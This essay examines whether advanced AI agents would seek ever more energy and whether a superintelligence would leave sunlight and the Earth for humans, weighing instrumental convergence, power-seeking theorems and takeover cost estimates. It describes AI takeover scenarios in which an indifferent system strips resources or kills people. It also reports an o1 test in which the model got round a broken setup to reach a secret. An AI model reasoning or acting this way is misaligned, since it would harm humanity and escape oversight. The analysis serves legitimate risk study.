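L = L∞ + A/C^α.

C is the training compute and A is a constant. L∞ is the error that no model can remove, because nobody's next word is fully predictable. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the error falls as C grows.

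Take α = 0.05 as an illustration. Ten times the compute then removes 11 per cent of the reducible error, and halving it takes a million times the compute. Forethought's estimate leaves 14 orders of magnitude between the energy AI uses now and the Sun's full output. If developers used all of that for training and changed nothing else, they would cut the reducible error by a factor of

10^(14 × 0.05) = 10^0.7 = 5.

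The answer is very sensitive to the exponent, which varies with the data, the training method and how much of the error is treated as irreducible. With an exponent of 0.15, the factor would be 126. The curve is also only a pattern in past results, and it may not continue for another 14 orders of magnitude.

A fivefold cut in error could be a small gain in capability or a huge one. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right finishes about one task in 23,000. If it makes a fifth as many mistakes, it finishes about one in seven. Prediction error is also an average over all words, most of which are easy to predict. If one word in a thousand depends on solving a hard problem, a model could go from never solving such problems to always solving them while its average error barely changed.

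Newer systems weaken the link further because they also use compute to reason before they answer. This can let them solve harder problems even if the underlying model gets no better at predicting text. The training curve shows diminishing returns on one measure from one use of compute, so it is weak evidence for a ceiling on capability.

### Ceilings that do not come from energy

Some tasks have a best possible performance. A cheap pocket device can play noughts and crosses perfectly, never losing a game, and more energy would not improve its play. Perrier's measure of intelligence also has a maximum, because it adds up scores on a finite list of tasks and no score can exceed 1.

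Prediction has a ceiling too. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, studies an ideal learner that considers every program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. If the shortest program that describes the source has H bits, the learner's total squared error is at most about 0.35H, however many predictions it makes. For a 400-bit source that is about 139 over an unlimited future. The average error therefore falls towards zero, and eventually the learner has almost nothing left to learn about that source. (No real computer can run this method exactly.)

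"Error" here means the gap between the learner's probabilities and the true ones. For a fair coin, the ideal learner discovers that heads has a probability of one half, but still guesses only half the tosses correctly. Other processes are predictable in principle but magnify small measurement errors. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only 20 days. Past some point, better instruments improve forecasts more than a better mind does, and each further gain takes more resources.

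Finding the right program can also take far more energy than using it. Özkural calculates that a learner searching without prior knowledge needs twice as much energy for each extra bit in the program it is looking for. He uses Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations so far. Even if testing a program took a single operation, that many operations would guarantee finding only programs of up to about 400 bits, or 50 typed characters. Using 10¹⁴ times as much energy would add 47 bits, or six characters.

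An agent can still learn more than 400 bits, because the energy required depends on how much is new to the learner. A learner that reaches a 400-bit program in ten steps of 40 bits, and can tell after each step that it is on the right track, needs about 10¹³ trials instead of 10¹²⁰. Özkural concludes that incremental learning is remarkably important. The calculation does apply to problems without such intermediate steps. If the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every combination, each additional yes-or-no choice doubles the work, and all the Sun's power would again let an agent handle only 47 more choices.

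Brains are limited by noise as well as energy. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes how heat makes the proteins that produce nerve signals open and close at random. Neurons average out this noise by using many of these proteins, so a nerve fibre thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres is too noisy to use. Doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead.

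Better organization has sometimes overcome such limits. Neurons are larger in bigger rodent brains but hardly any larger in bigger primate brains, so a rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to have as many neurons as a human has in a 1.4-kilogram brain. Evolution can only modify existing parts, whereas engineers can replace the whole design, so the limits of neurons are weak evidence of the limits of machines.

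Whether an agent reaches the best possible performance before it runs short of energy depends on the task. In simple games, and in predicting sources it has already learned, it does so long before. In blind searches it runs short of energy first, although more would hardly help. Energy matters most for work that an agent can divide among many copies of itself, such as running experiments or designing machines, because twice the energy supports roughly twice as many copies. A limit on energy therefore restricts the amount of thinking much more than the quality of the best thinking.

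### Murphy's argument about economic growth

Thomas Murphy, a physicist at the University of California San Diego, argues in *Limits to economic growth* (2022) that the economy cannot keep growing for long once energy use stops growing. He had made the case earlier in *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), a post on his blog Do the Math. The post starts from the fact that American energy use has grown by about 2.9 per cent a year since 1650.

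Economists reply that growth can "decouple" from energy, and to some extent it has. World energy use has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year and the economy by 3, so the energy used per dollar of output has fallen by about 1.1 per cent a year. Murphy accepts that activities such as counselling and art dealing need few physical resources, and asks what would happen if they supplied all further growth.

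He supposes that physical growth stops when half the economy depends on physical resources, and that the total keeps growing by 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold a century. After t years the physical share is

50% × 10^(−t/100),

which is 5 per cent after 100 years and 0.5 per cent after 200. Food, energy and materials would become almost free. Murphy considers this absurd, because everyone needs them and the supply is fixed. One rich person could buy them all and raise the price. He concludes that the physical share must stop falling at some level, and that the whole economy then stops growing. In his example the share stops at 25 per cent, which lets the economy only double after physical growth ends. At 2.3 per cent a year, that takes 30 years.

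In a 2012 reply, later reposted on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith points out that air is essential, finite and free. Anyone who tried to buy it all would drive up its price until they had to stop, and would probably lose money. Growth could also come from better virtual goods, and people who refused to live in a virtual world would not stop others from becoming richer.

The comparison with air is weak, because air is free only as long as there is more than people can use. Energy at its limit would have competing uses, so it would keep a price. But a lasting price does not stop growth. Suppose that people always spend a quarter of their income on physical goods, whose quantity is fixed, and the rest on services that improve by 2 per cent a year. Official statistics measure real growth roughly by weighting each part's growth by its share of spending:

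0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 per cent a year.

The physical goods become steadily more expensive relative to services, their share of spending never falls, and the economy keeps growing. Murphy's conclusion requires the physical share to stop falling even at constant prices, and his argument about scarcity does not show that it must.

A stronger objection is that services might also need a minimum amount of energy. In *The outer limits* (2022), a university press release, Murphy says that virtual life also needs physical resources to build and run computers, and gives bitcoin mining as an example. He adds that efficiency gains are running out. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 per cent of their energy into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. He also argues that some past decoupling was illusory because countries such as Switzerland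 moved energy-intensive production abroad.

These points suggest that each lamp, journey or hour of computing needs a minimum amount of energy, but they leave open the possibility that a song or a medical treatment could keep improving without using more. Murphy himself accepts that innovation and "qualitative development" could continue. Smith counts such improvement as growth but expects growth to end anyway, because people will eventually be satisfied, perhaps by learning to change their own desires. Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call growth, and neither shows how long quality can keep rising.

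### Sandberg and Manheim's limit on value

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that quality cannot rise for ever either. Their argument covers anything an agent could value, from money to moral good, and has four premises:

1. An agent can reach only a finite amount of matter and has only a finite time to use it. The cosmic event horizon limits the matter. The time ends when matter has decayed and the universe has run down so far that nothing done today can determine what happens.
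2. A finite amount of matter in a finite space can be in only finitely many distinguishable states. For the Milky Way, they put the maximum at 10¹³⁴ bits, or 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁶ by Bekenstein's bound.
3. Value depends on the state of the physical world, or on the judgement of a physical brain.
4. Value matters to a decision only through comparisons between the outcomes that the decision could bring about.

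It follows that an agent chooses among finitely many outcomes, and the best is only finitely many steps above the worst.

Sandberg and Manheim argue that finite numbers can represent even the view that some things, such as a human life, are infinitely better than others, such as a banana. Suppose someone prefers any amount of A to any amount of B, and any amount of B to any amount of C, and the universe has room for at most nine of each. If each C is worth 1, each B 10 and each A 100, then a single A is worth more than nine Bs and nine Cs together, which total 99. If there is room for M of each, the values 1, M + 1 and (M + 1)² preserve the same preferences.

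The preprint gives A a value of M² + 1, which is too low because with M = 9 it is 82, less than the value of nine Bs. Correcting it to (M + 1)² leaves the conclusion unchanged, since that value is also finite.

Infinite value could also arise from how an agent treats probabilities. An agent that would give up a guaranteed gain for any chance of some prize, however small, behaves as if the prize had infinite value. Sandberg and Manheim imagine Robert, who believes he has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of receiving $100 billion. Even if the money arrived, no bank statement or newspaper report would be strong enough evidence for him to rationally believe he had won. They argue that decisions should ignore probabilities too small for any possible evidence to overcome. This is one of their weaker steps, because Robert might want the money to reach his children even if he never believes that it did.

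### How much the limit restricts growth

Sandberg and Manheim also claim that economic growth must average well under one per cent a year over the next 100,000 years. At two per cent, the economy would become 10⁸⁶⁰ times as large. Even if people instantly turned all the mass of the Milky Way into 4 × 10⁴⁰ humans, each producing 10¹⁰⁰ dollars of value a year, the average return on everything humanity could invest today would be only 0.3 per cent a year.

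The figure of 10¹⁰⁰ dollars is extremely generous, but it is an assumption about people rather than a law of physics. The physical limit is far higher. A memory of 10¹³⁴ bits has 2^(10¹³⁴) possible states, a number with 3 × 10¹³³ digits, whereas 10⁸⁶⁰ has 861. If each state could be worth one unit more than the one before, value could grow by two per cent a year for about 10¹³⁵ years before the states ran out. Because the number of states is finite, value must have a maximum, but this does not show that growth must slow at any date that matters. To show that, Sandberg and Manheim need a limit on how much value a given amount of matter can produce. Such a limit is plausible, but their premises do not give a number for it.

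The argument also does not measure the maximum in units comparable to joules. Doubling all of an agent's values changes none of its choices, so the size of the largest value depends on an arbitrary scale.

### Objections to the limit

Someone might reject premise 3 and hold that value does not depend on physical states. Sandberg and Manheim reply that an agent can act on a value only if something physical, such as a brain, represents it and compares it with others. This defends their claim about decisions, but it does not refute a philosopher who believes that value exists whether or not anyone can act on it. That philosopher could accept everything they say about choices and still call that value infinite.

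Another objection comes from the comments on *The Upper Limit of Value*, Manheim's post announcing the paper. If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many exact copies of each agent. Under some decision theories, an agent should choose as if it were choosing for all its copies, so even a trivial choice would then make an infinite difference. Sandberg and Manheim assume instead that only the effects an agent causes should count. They find it "a bit perverse" to base ethics on the rival theories, since people usually defend those theories by the good results they bring, but this only casts doubt on the theories and does not refute them.

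The most serious doubt is about the physics. Sandberg and Manheim argue that scientific revolutions have tended to add limits rather than remove them, as relativity did with the speed of light. A commenter accepts that they are probably right but puts the chance that physics allows infinities above 0.1 per cent. In a standard expected value calculation, even a 0.1 per cent chance of infinite value has infinite expected value, so it outweighs every finite consideration. Manheim answers that physics would have to be wrong in very specific ways, and that it seems hard to justify neglecting the huge finite value that almost certainly exists for so small a chance.

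His answer describes an unwelcome result without showing where the calculation goes wrong, and the paper concedes that any probability of error makes the expected value infinite. In a later note on *The Upper Limit of Value*, Manheim still considers the practical question settled, because most choices do not involve such infinities. Tarsney and Wilkinson disagree in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*. They say that physical scenarios in which our actions have infinite predictable effects are improbable but possible, and that these scenarios leave substantial problems unresolved.

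## Whether all agents come to want and use the same energy

An agent may stop seeking more energy even if it could always find a use for it. Premise 4 is that agents do keep expanding, and premise 3 is that they all draw on the same sources. Writers defend premise 4 by arguing that more energy helps with almost any goal, that growing agents come to outnumber those content with what they have, or that thermodynamics drives systems to use more energy. Each argument has its own assumptions, and none establishes premise 3.

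### From goals to resources

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argues from agents' goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he claims that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is to acquire resources, and his *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) lists these as space, time, free energy and matter. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games, which has a reason to get more computing power because it would then play better. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), he adds that an agent gains by acquiring resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from taking them. Since most resources are in outer space, he expects such agents to explore it.

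Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this thesis instrumental convergence. For energy, it needs three assumptions:

- The agent chooses whatever best serves its goal.
- More energy would serve that goal.
- Getting the energy costs the goal less than the energy adds.

Omohundro supports the first by pointing out that inconsistent agents lose out. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, and competitors can profit from such a person. Bostrom answers that an agent loses little by being inconsistent if it does not expect to meet such competitors. An agent could therefore be very capable without always choosing the best action.

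The last assumption, that all agents come to want and use the same energy, is the most disputed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. A machine whose goal is to deliver a carton of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by stopping to gather resources.

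Bostrom expects expansion to eventually require so little sacrifice that differences in what agents want will hardly matter. Once someone can build a probe that copies itself, one successful launch could start the settlement of much of the observable universe. Even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to defend the planet or to calculate how best to run it. Gallow replies that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so nobody can assume that expansion requires less sacrifice as intelligence rises. This is true of sacrifices such as lost time, but the energy required is the same for everyone. For example, a solar panel that takes a year to generate the energy used to make it will do so whatever its owner wants.

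### Agents that might stop

An agent with a goal it can fully achieve may still have reason to expand, because it can keep checking whether it has succeeded. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them repeatedly, and it would go on gathering resources for more checks if it had nothing better to do. Suppose it begins with a one-in-a-thousand chance of having made a mistake, and each check makes this chance ten times smaller. If checking has no downside for the agent, it never stops. If it gives up a billionth of the value of success with each check, it stops after six. A limited goal therefore ends expansion only when expansion has some downside for the agent, but that downside can be tiny.

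Designers could also build an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016) that this may not be safe, because one such plan would be to build a second, very powerful agent that maximizes the goal.

Discounting the future restrains expansion less than one might expect. Suppose that an agent discounts at a rate r and can launch a probe t years from now. The probe costs c when it leaves and gathers resources worth b after a delay of d years. In today's terms, the launch is worthwhile if

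b e^(−r(t+d)) > c e^(−rt), or b e^(−rd) > c.

The date t cancels out, so, as Bostrom points out, no moment arrives after which the agent loses interest in expanding. But the delay does matter. If reaching a nearby star and building collectors there takes 40 years, an agent that discounts at three per cent a year still counts 30 per cent of the star's value. At fifty per cent a year it counts only two billionths, but a probe takes so little energy compared with a star's output that the launch would still be worthwhile. Light takes 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. At three per cent a year, that delay divides the value of the whole galaxy by more than 10³²⁰⁰⁰, so the agent would fill the Milky Way but not leave it.

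A cautious agent has a better reason to stay small, because expansion creates distant copies that it cannot supervise. If each colony has one chance in a thousand of turning on its founder, an agent with a thousand colonies has a 63 per cent chance of facing at least one rebellion. Bostrom accepts that a ruling agent unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that could help rebels. But staying small is also risky if rivals may exist, and extra resources can be used to build defences, so caution could lead to either choice.

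An agent's values can directly rule out expansion. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an agent whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a milder case, in which states seek power without destroying every competitor, in part because they may care somewhat about the people in other states. An agent that refuses to take what others use might still collect all the unused starlight, so this kind of restraint weakens the conclusion about rivalry more than it weakens premise 4.

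In each of these cases the agent must also keep its goal for as long as the expansion lasts. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, an agent that sets out to fill a galaxy might later drop the plan without being irrational.

### What the formal results show

Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalized the argument. Their model universe consists of separate regions, and an agent's total score is the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each region. Its actions can use up resources or yield more. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that replaces everything it uses in a region and yields something extra, as building solar panels can. They prove that if the agent doesn't care about a region, and the resources from a cheap lunch there would let it score higher elsewhere than it otherwise could, then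 every best plan takes resources from that region. Leaving the region alone would lower the agent's total score, because it would do worse elsewhere without gaining anything in that region.

An agent that cares a little about a region may still take its resources. If the agent loses at most 5 points by disturbing the region and gains 8 by using the resources elsewhere, it takes them. Similarly, the agent prefers trade only while trade brings in more than force would.

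The result depends on the model's assumptions that the agent always finds the best plan and that unused resources are never a burden. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that we may learn little from the model about the strategies that real, limited systems would find. They also acknowledge that it handles other agents only by assuming that the main agent can predict the results of its actions.

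In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved related theorems in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power". Their idea is that an agent tends to keep its options open whatever its goal. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a room where the agent can choose any of nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it takes the second door nine times out of ten. The same reasoning applies to energy if having more of it makes more outcomes available.

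Gallow finds a similar bias but doubts that it amounts to a desire for resources. He imagines an agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, so that it is as likely to favour any one complete state of the world as any other. In a single decision between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or several decisions in a row, it is more likely to favour actions that leave less to chance, keep its present desires, or allow more choices later, but none of these is a bias towards resources as such.

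Keeping more choices open can mean risking death. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing roulette allows more possible sequences of choices, so an agent with randomly chosen desires would usually prefer it.

His result is a good answer to the claim that intelligence alone makes an agent seek energy, but it has less force against the claim that AI systems with ordinary goals would do so. Gallow's random desires need not be for anything in particular, since they can assign completely unrelated values to two worlds that differ by a single atom. People build machines to cure diseases or make goods, and energy plainly helps with those. The argument for instrumental convergence also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and *Promotionalism, Orthogonality,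 and Instrumental Convergence* argues that neither of the two existing kinds, one based on probability and the other on fit, can support the dangerous version of the thesis.

### Selection for growth

The argument from selection does not depend on what most agents want. If a few agents grow and the rest do not, the growers end up with most of the energy.

Suppose two agents each use 10 terawatts, about half of what humanity uses now. One is content with that, while the other increases its use by three per cent a year and soon has to continue that growth in space.

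| Years | Grower's power | Contented agent's power | Contented agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 terawatts | 10 terawatts | 50 per cent |
| 100 | 190 terawatts | 10 terawatts | 5 per cent |
| 500 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ watts | 10 terawatts | 1 part in 2.6 million |
| 1,000 | 6.9 × 10²⁵ watts | 10 terawatts | 1 part in 7 trillion |

After 1,000 years the contented agent still has its 10 terawatts, though its share of the total has almost vanished. If 10 terawatts was all it wanted, it is as well off as before. The smaller share harms it only if it needs something that depends on relative size, such as influence over common decisions or the ability to defend itself.

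At that point the grower uses 18 per cent of the Sun's output, and 58 years later it would need all of it. From then on, it can grow within the solar system only by using energy more efficiently, finding a better way to use the Sun's fuel, or taking what others hold. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that a superintelligence would not spare even the sunlight that reaches the Earth.)

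Growers gain share only if agents differ in how much they expand and their copies or successors inherit the difference. Contented agents lose what they already have only if they also compete with growers for the same supply. Growers can be very rare at first. If one agent among a billion equals grows by three per cent a year and the others stay the same size, it will be as large as all the others combined after about 700 years.

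A single ruling agent could prevent this by controlling how its copies grow, as could a binding agreement among several agents. Both would require detecting the growers in time. Growers that start as one in a billion take about 545 years to reach one per cent of the total, which leaves plenty of time to notice them. If they doubled every eight months, they would take less than 16 years. Bostrom suggests that artificial agents might make unusually reliable agreements, since an agent could make keeping its word a final goal and let others inspect it to verify that it had.

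Selection also stops favouring fast growth once no unused supply is left. It may then favour agents that keep what they have or manage with less. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and digests part of its own brain. The animal evolved to give up an organ that uses a lot of energy once it no longer needs it. Selection therefore supports premise 4 well where energy is unclaimed and nobody controls expansion, but much less elsewhere.

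### The maximum power principle

In 1922 the mathematician Alfred Lotka argued that natural selection increases the total flow of energy through living things, as long as some usable energy remains untapped. For example, if a plant can grow where nothing grows now, its descendants will probably spread there. The ecologist Howard Odum later developed this into the maximum power principle, which holds that the systems that prevail are the ones that put energy to use fastest.

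Maximum power and maximum efficiency can require different settings. A battery with internal resistance delivers useful power in proportion to η(1 − η), where η is the share of its energy that reaches the device it runs. Useful power is greatest when η is one half, which wastes half of the battery's energy. At an efficiency of 90 per cent, the battery delivers only 36 per cent of that maximum power but does 1.8 times as much work before it runs out. An agent racing a rival might choose maximum power, while one with a private store and plenty of time would choose the higher efficiency. Which of them prevails depends on the competition, so the principle is a claim about selection and has the same limits.

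Later writers treat the drive to use more energy as a law of physics. Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022 and calls for the fastest possible technological progress, described its aim as following the "will of the universe" towards civilizations that capture and use more free energy. Zhu and Zhu write that open systems naturally evolve to maximize the flow and dissipation of energy, and that halting the growth of intelligence would contradict the nature of life. They cite the constructal law, the engineer Adrian Bejan's claim that flowing systems evolve to let their currents pass more easily.

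The second law of thermodynamics establishes much less, because it sets no speed at which entropy must rise. Coal lay underground for 300 million years without burning, although burning it would have increased entropy. Some systems even settle into the state that dissipates the least energy. When a current of two amperes flows through two one-ohm resistors in parallel, one ampere goes through each, and together they give off two watts of heat. Forcing the whole current through one resistor would give off four watts.

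Supporters of a thermodynamic drive often cite the physicist Jeremy England. In 2013 he showed that anything that copies itself at a rate g and decays at a rate δ must raise total entropy by at least k ln(g/δ) with each copy. If it copies itself ten billion times as fast as it decays, this minimum corresponds to about 10⁻¹⁹ joules of heat at room temperature. Like the Landauer limit, this is only a minimum, and it does not cause anything to copy itself. England has also proposed that matter under a steady supply of energy sometimes settles into arrangements that absorb more of it. This happens in some models, but in others the matter settles into arrangements that absorb less.

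If the goal were to dissipate as much energy as possible, intelligence would be a poor way to reach it. The Earth already turns all the sunlight it absorbs into heat, with or without life. It reflects the other 30 per cent of incoming sunlight, mostly from clouds and air. Absorbing that light too would add about 2,500 times as much heat as all human energy use now releases.

Even a true law about what systems do would not establish what an agent should do. Urging people to pursue faster growth makes sense only if they can avoid it, and in that case the argument for growth needs some further reason to think growth is good. Zhu and Zhu offer one, which is that changing environments eventually wipe out systems that stop adapting. But adapting need not mean using more energy, as the sea squirt shows. Zhu and Zhu also describe four paths that society could choose, including one on which total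 heat output falls below its present level and stays there. Society could not choose that path if physics made growth unavoidable.

### Shared sources and separate niches

Agents that all want energy might not want it from the same place. Sunlight, nuclear fuel and the energy matter releases as it falls under gravity can serve almost any purpose, so in principle any agent could use them. Whether two agents compete depends on where they are, what form of energy they can use and how much they need.

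Plants, people and data centres use different forms of energy, so their supplies overlap only partly. Plants run on sunlight and store roughly 100 terawatts of it as living matter. People run on food, at about 100 watts each, or 0.8 terawatts for everyone. Data centres run on electricity, which can come from sunlight, gas or uranium. Electricity from any of these sources can also grow food by lighting an indoor farm, but the losses are so large that feeding one person takes several kilowatts.

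The most direct conflict is over land. Solar farms deliver about 10 watts per square metre of ground, so they could supply the 55 gigawatts that data centres used on average in 2025 from 5,500 square kilometres. The world has about 15 million square kilometres of cropland. If data centres' demand grew by 15 per cent a year and solar farms on the ground met all of it, the farms would cover an equal area in about 57 years. Small agents can avoid such conflicts in some ways that very large ones cannot. Solar farms could be built in deserts first, or in orbit. They might even share fields with crops, because leaves use only visible light, which carries a little under half of the Sun's energy, and panels could be designed to collect the infrared.

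Agents that depend on the same star can use its energy one after the other, with little competition, if they run at different temperatures. One agent might be a Dyson swarm that completely surrounds the Sun at about the Earth's distance and runs at 400 K. All the energy it uses ends up as heat, which it radiates outwards. A second swarm, sixteen times as far out and running at 100 K, could collect that heat and turn up to 1 − 100/400 = 75 per cent of it into work. Erasing a bit takes a quarter as much energy at 100 K as at 400 K, so with ideal engines the outer swarm could erase about three times as many bits a second as the inner one. If the inner swarm disappeared, the outer one could get only about 30 per cent more work from direct sunlight than it had got from the heat.

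Distance keeps agents from competing for energy only until one of them expands, and within the solar system an agent near the Sun can block the light of everyone farther out. An efficient agent that needs very little power can live on light too faint to sustain a wasteful one. Where both can live, though, the efficient agent can justify using more resources to obtain each joule because it gets more out of it.

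Agents with different timescales can also compete for a shared stock of energy. SC2_Alexandros (2025), in a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that any superintelligence that wants to last as long as possible will almost certainly try to dim the Sun to save its hydrogen. By a rule of thumb for somewhat heavier stars, removing half of a star's mass cuts its light to about one-eleventh and makes it last nearly six times as long. The post gives no good evidence that such agents would nearly always choose this, and a patient agent might use another star instead. But if a patient agent and a hurried one both depended on the Sun, they would conflict, because keeping the Sun bright for the hurried agent would use up hydrogen that the patient one wants to save.

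## Whether a superintelligence would leave energy for humans

The Sun is the one energy source that humanity and a growing AI system would almost certainly share. Many effective accelerationists expect no conflict over it because the solar system is so large. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI system could take nearly all the rest without reducing the sunlight that people depend on.

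Yudkowsky answered them in 2024 in *The Sun is big*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Leaving the Earth its sunlight would use up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy available to a superintelligence with a Dyson swarm. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and he does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. Because the share is so small, a weak reason to leave the light would be enough, but the superintelligence would still need one. A system that cares about nothing on Earth has no such reason, and giving up the light would make it slightly worse at achieving everything it does care about.

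Some readers objected that Arnault gives to charity, and that people are asking to keep something they already have. Both points might sway a person, but an indifferent agent would consider only what it could do with the light. Yudkowsky's reply therefore defeats the argument from size, and he claims no more than that. He adds that if a system did care about people, the solar system would not need to be large for it to leave them enough energy. All human bodies together run on about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

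His reply also assumes that some system will seek all the sunlight. He expects AI companies to replace any system that settles for a small solar panel, because a more driven one earns more. As evidence he cites a security test of OpenAI's 2024 model o1. The program it was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found a misconfigured control interface and started a new copy of the program with a command that printed the secret text. This shows persistence at a limited task, but it is weak evidence that a system would keep seeking energy after finishing its task.

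### The gap and the heat

Collectors around the Sun would have to leave more than an Earth-sized gap to keep sunlight reaching the Earth. The Earth moves, so a collector that is harmless today may block its light next month. A permanent ring left open in the plane of the Earth's orbit would avoid this, and by one estimate it would take up 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sky as seen from the Sun.

That estimate treats the Sun as a point. The real Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth, and light from its whole disc converges on us. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, 57.9 million kilometres, this light fills a beam about 860,000 kilometres wide. A ring of that width covers

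860,000 / (2 × 57,900,000) = 0.7 per cent

of a swarm at that distance. The ring would not stay empty by itself either, because every free orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice. A better plan is for each collector to turn edge-on whenever it passes between the Sun and the Earth. The moving gap this creates covers only 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm. Collectors beyond the Earth's orbit could then catch the light that passes through the gap and misses the planet, which brings the loss back towards Yudkowsky's figure.

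A swarm's waste heat is a harder problem than its shade. A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would eventually radiate all the energy it collects. If it radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive as much power in infrared as it now receives in sunlight, about 340 watts per square metre of its surface. Together with the sunlight through the gap, this would warm the surface by roughly 50 to 70 K. Even a swarm that collected one per cent of the Sun's output would add 3.4 watts per square metre, which would warm the Earth by nearly 3 K once climate feedbacks are included.

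The swarm would have to send its heat away from the Earth. A flat radiator emits nothing along its own plane, so keeping the radiators edge-on to the Earth would prevent most of the heat from reaching it, if the backs of the collectors were also well insulated. This would require extra material and constant steering, but very little energy.

### The price of delay

A system trying to reach other galaxies would lose far more by delaying its expansion than by leaving sunlight for humans. But the expansion would begin on Earth, and the fastest way to build the first factories might make the planet uninhabitable.

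Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, describes how an indifferent system might reason. Burning living things for energy would let it think, build or launch probes a little sooner, so it could reach some galaxies before they pass beyond the cosmic event horizon. It can take energy from both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as harvesting the biosphere yields more energy than the harvesting uses.

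All living matter holds about 2 × 10²² joules, as much as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a day and a half. An economy using 95 times as much energy as today's could run on that for four months. A finished Dyson swarm would collect that much in about 50 millionths of a second. The biosphere is therefore worth burning only in the early stages of expansion, when time is also most valuable.

The next table compares the losses for a system that could reach every star within range of probes travelling at 99 per cent of light speed, using Ord's estimate of the loss from each year of delay.

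| What the system gives up | Share of everything it could reach |
|---|---|
| The Earth's sunlight, for the life of the Sun | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.7 per cent of the Sun's output, for the life of the Sun | 8 × 10⁻²³ |
| One second | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| One month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The comparison is different for a superintelligence that never leaves the solar system. The Sun has a little over five billion years left, so each year of delay wastes about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its remaining light. By giving up the Earth's share, the superintelligence loses as much light as it would by delaying two and a half years.

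Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed in a comment on Soares's post that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI system down by something closer to a month than a year, and that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year.

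The length of the delay depends on how fast industry can grow in space. Suppose a considerate system stops expanding on the Earth at 95 times present energy use, which with feedbacks would warm the planet by 3 K, while a ruthless system continues to 11,000 times, where the surface boils. The difference is about seven doublings. If industry grows half as fast in space as on the Earth, the considerate system's delay equals the time the ruthless one needs for those seven doublings. That is nearly four months if industry on the Earth doubles every 16 days, and almost five years if it doubles every eight months. Even a five-year delay would lose only a billionth of the reachable galaxies, so Christiano and Greenblatt are right that the loss is tiny for a patient system.

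The result is very different for an impatient system. One that discounts the future at 50 per cent a year counts a month's delay as a 4 per cent loss, over two billion times the patient system's loss. Greenblatt notes that impatience also partly compensates for this, because an impatient system has less to gain from a slow seizure of power and more reason to accept a deal with people now.

### Reasons to pay a small price

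Christiano's main reply is that a system only has to care about people very slightly. A trillionth of human output is about $100 a year, and societies spend far more than that on causes including the environment and gods that most people doubt exist. He expects AI systems' preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways a system might come to care a little about the civilization that created it.

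However, "a little" has to be enough to justify the delay. Suppose that a system values humanity's survival as much as the energy of one star, and values every star equally. It would leave a gap in its swarm, since that would give up less than a billionth of one star's energy. But the expansion of the universe puts about 600 stars out of reach every second, so the system would accept only a delay of less than two milliseconds. A system that gave each of its concerns a small share of its resources, as governments do, could easily accept a delay of months. Christiano's reply holds only if AI systems are more like governments than like the first system.

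The system must also care about the people who actually exist. Soares thinks it moderately likely that a system would care a bit about something like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation and dispose of the originals. A system that cared slightly about people might also have other slight wishes about them, some of them cruel. And a system that wanted only to keep people alive could do so with fewer resources than preserving the Earth would require. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt mentions shelters, or scanning people's brains and running them as software, which might take around a trillionth of the system's resources.

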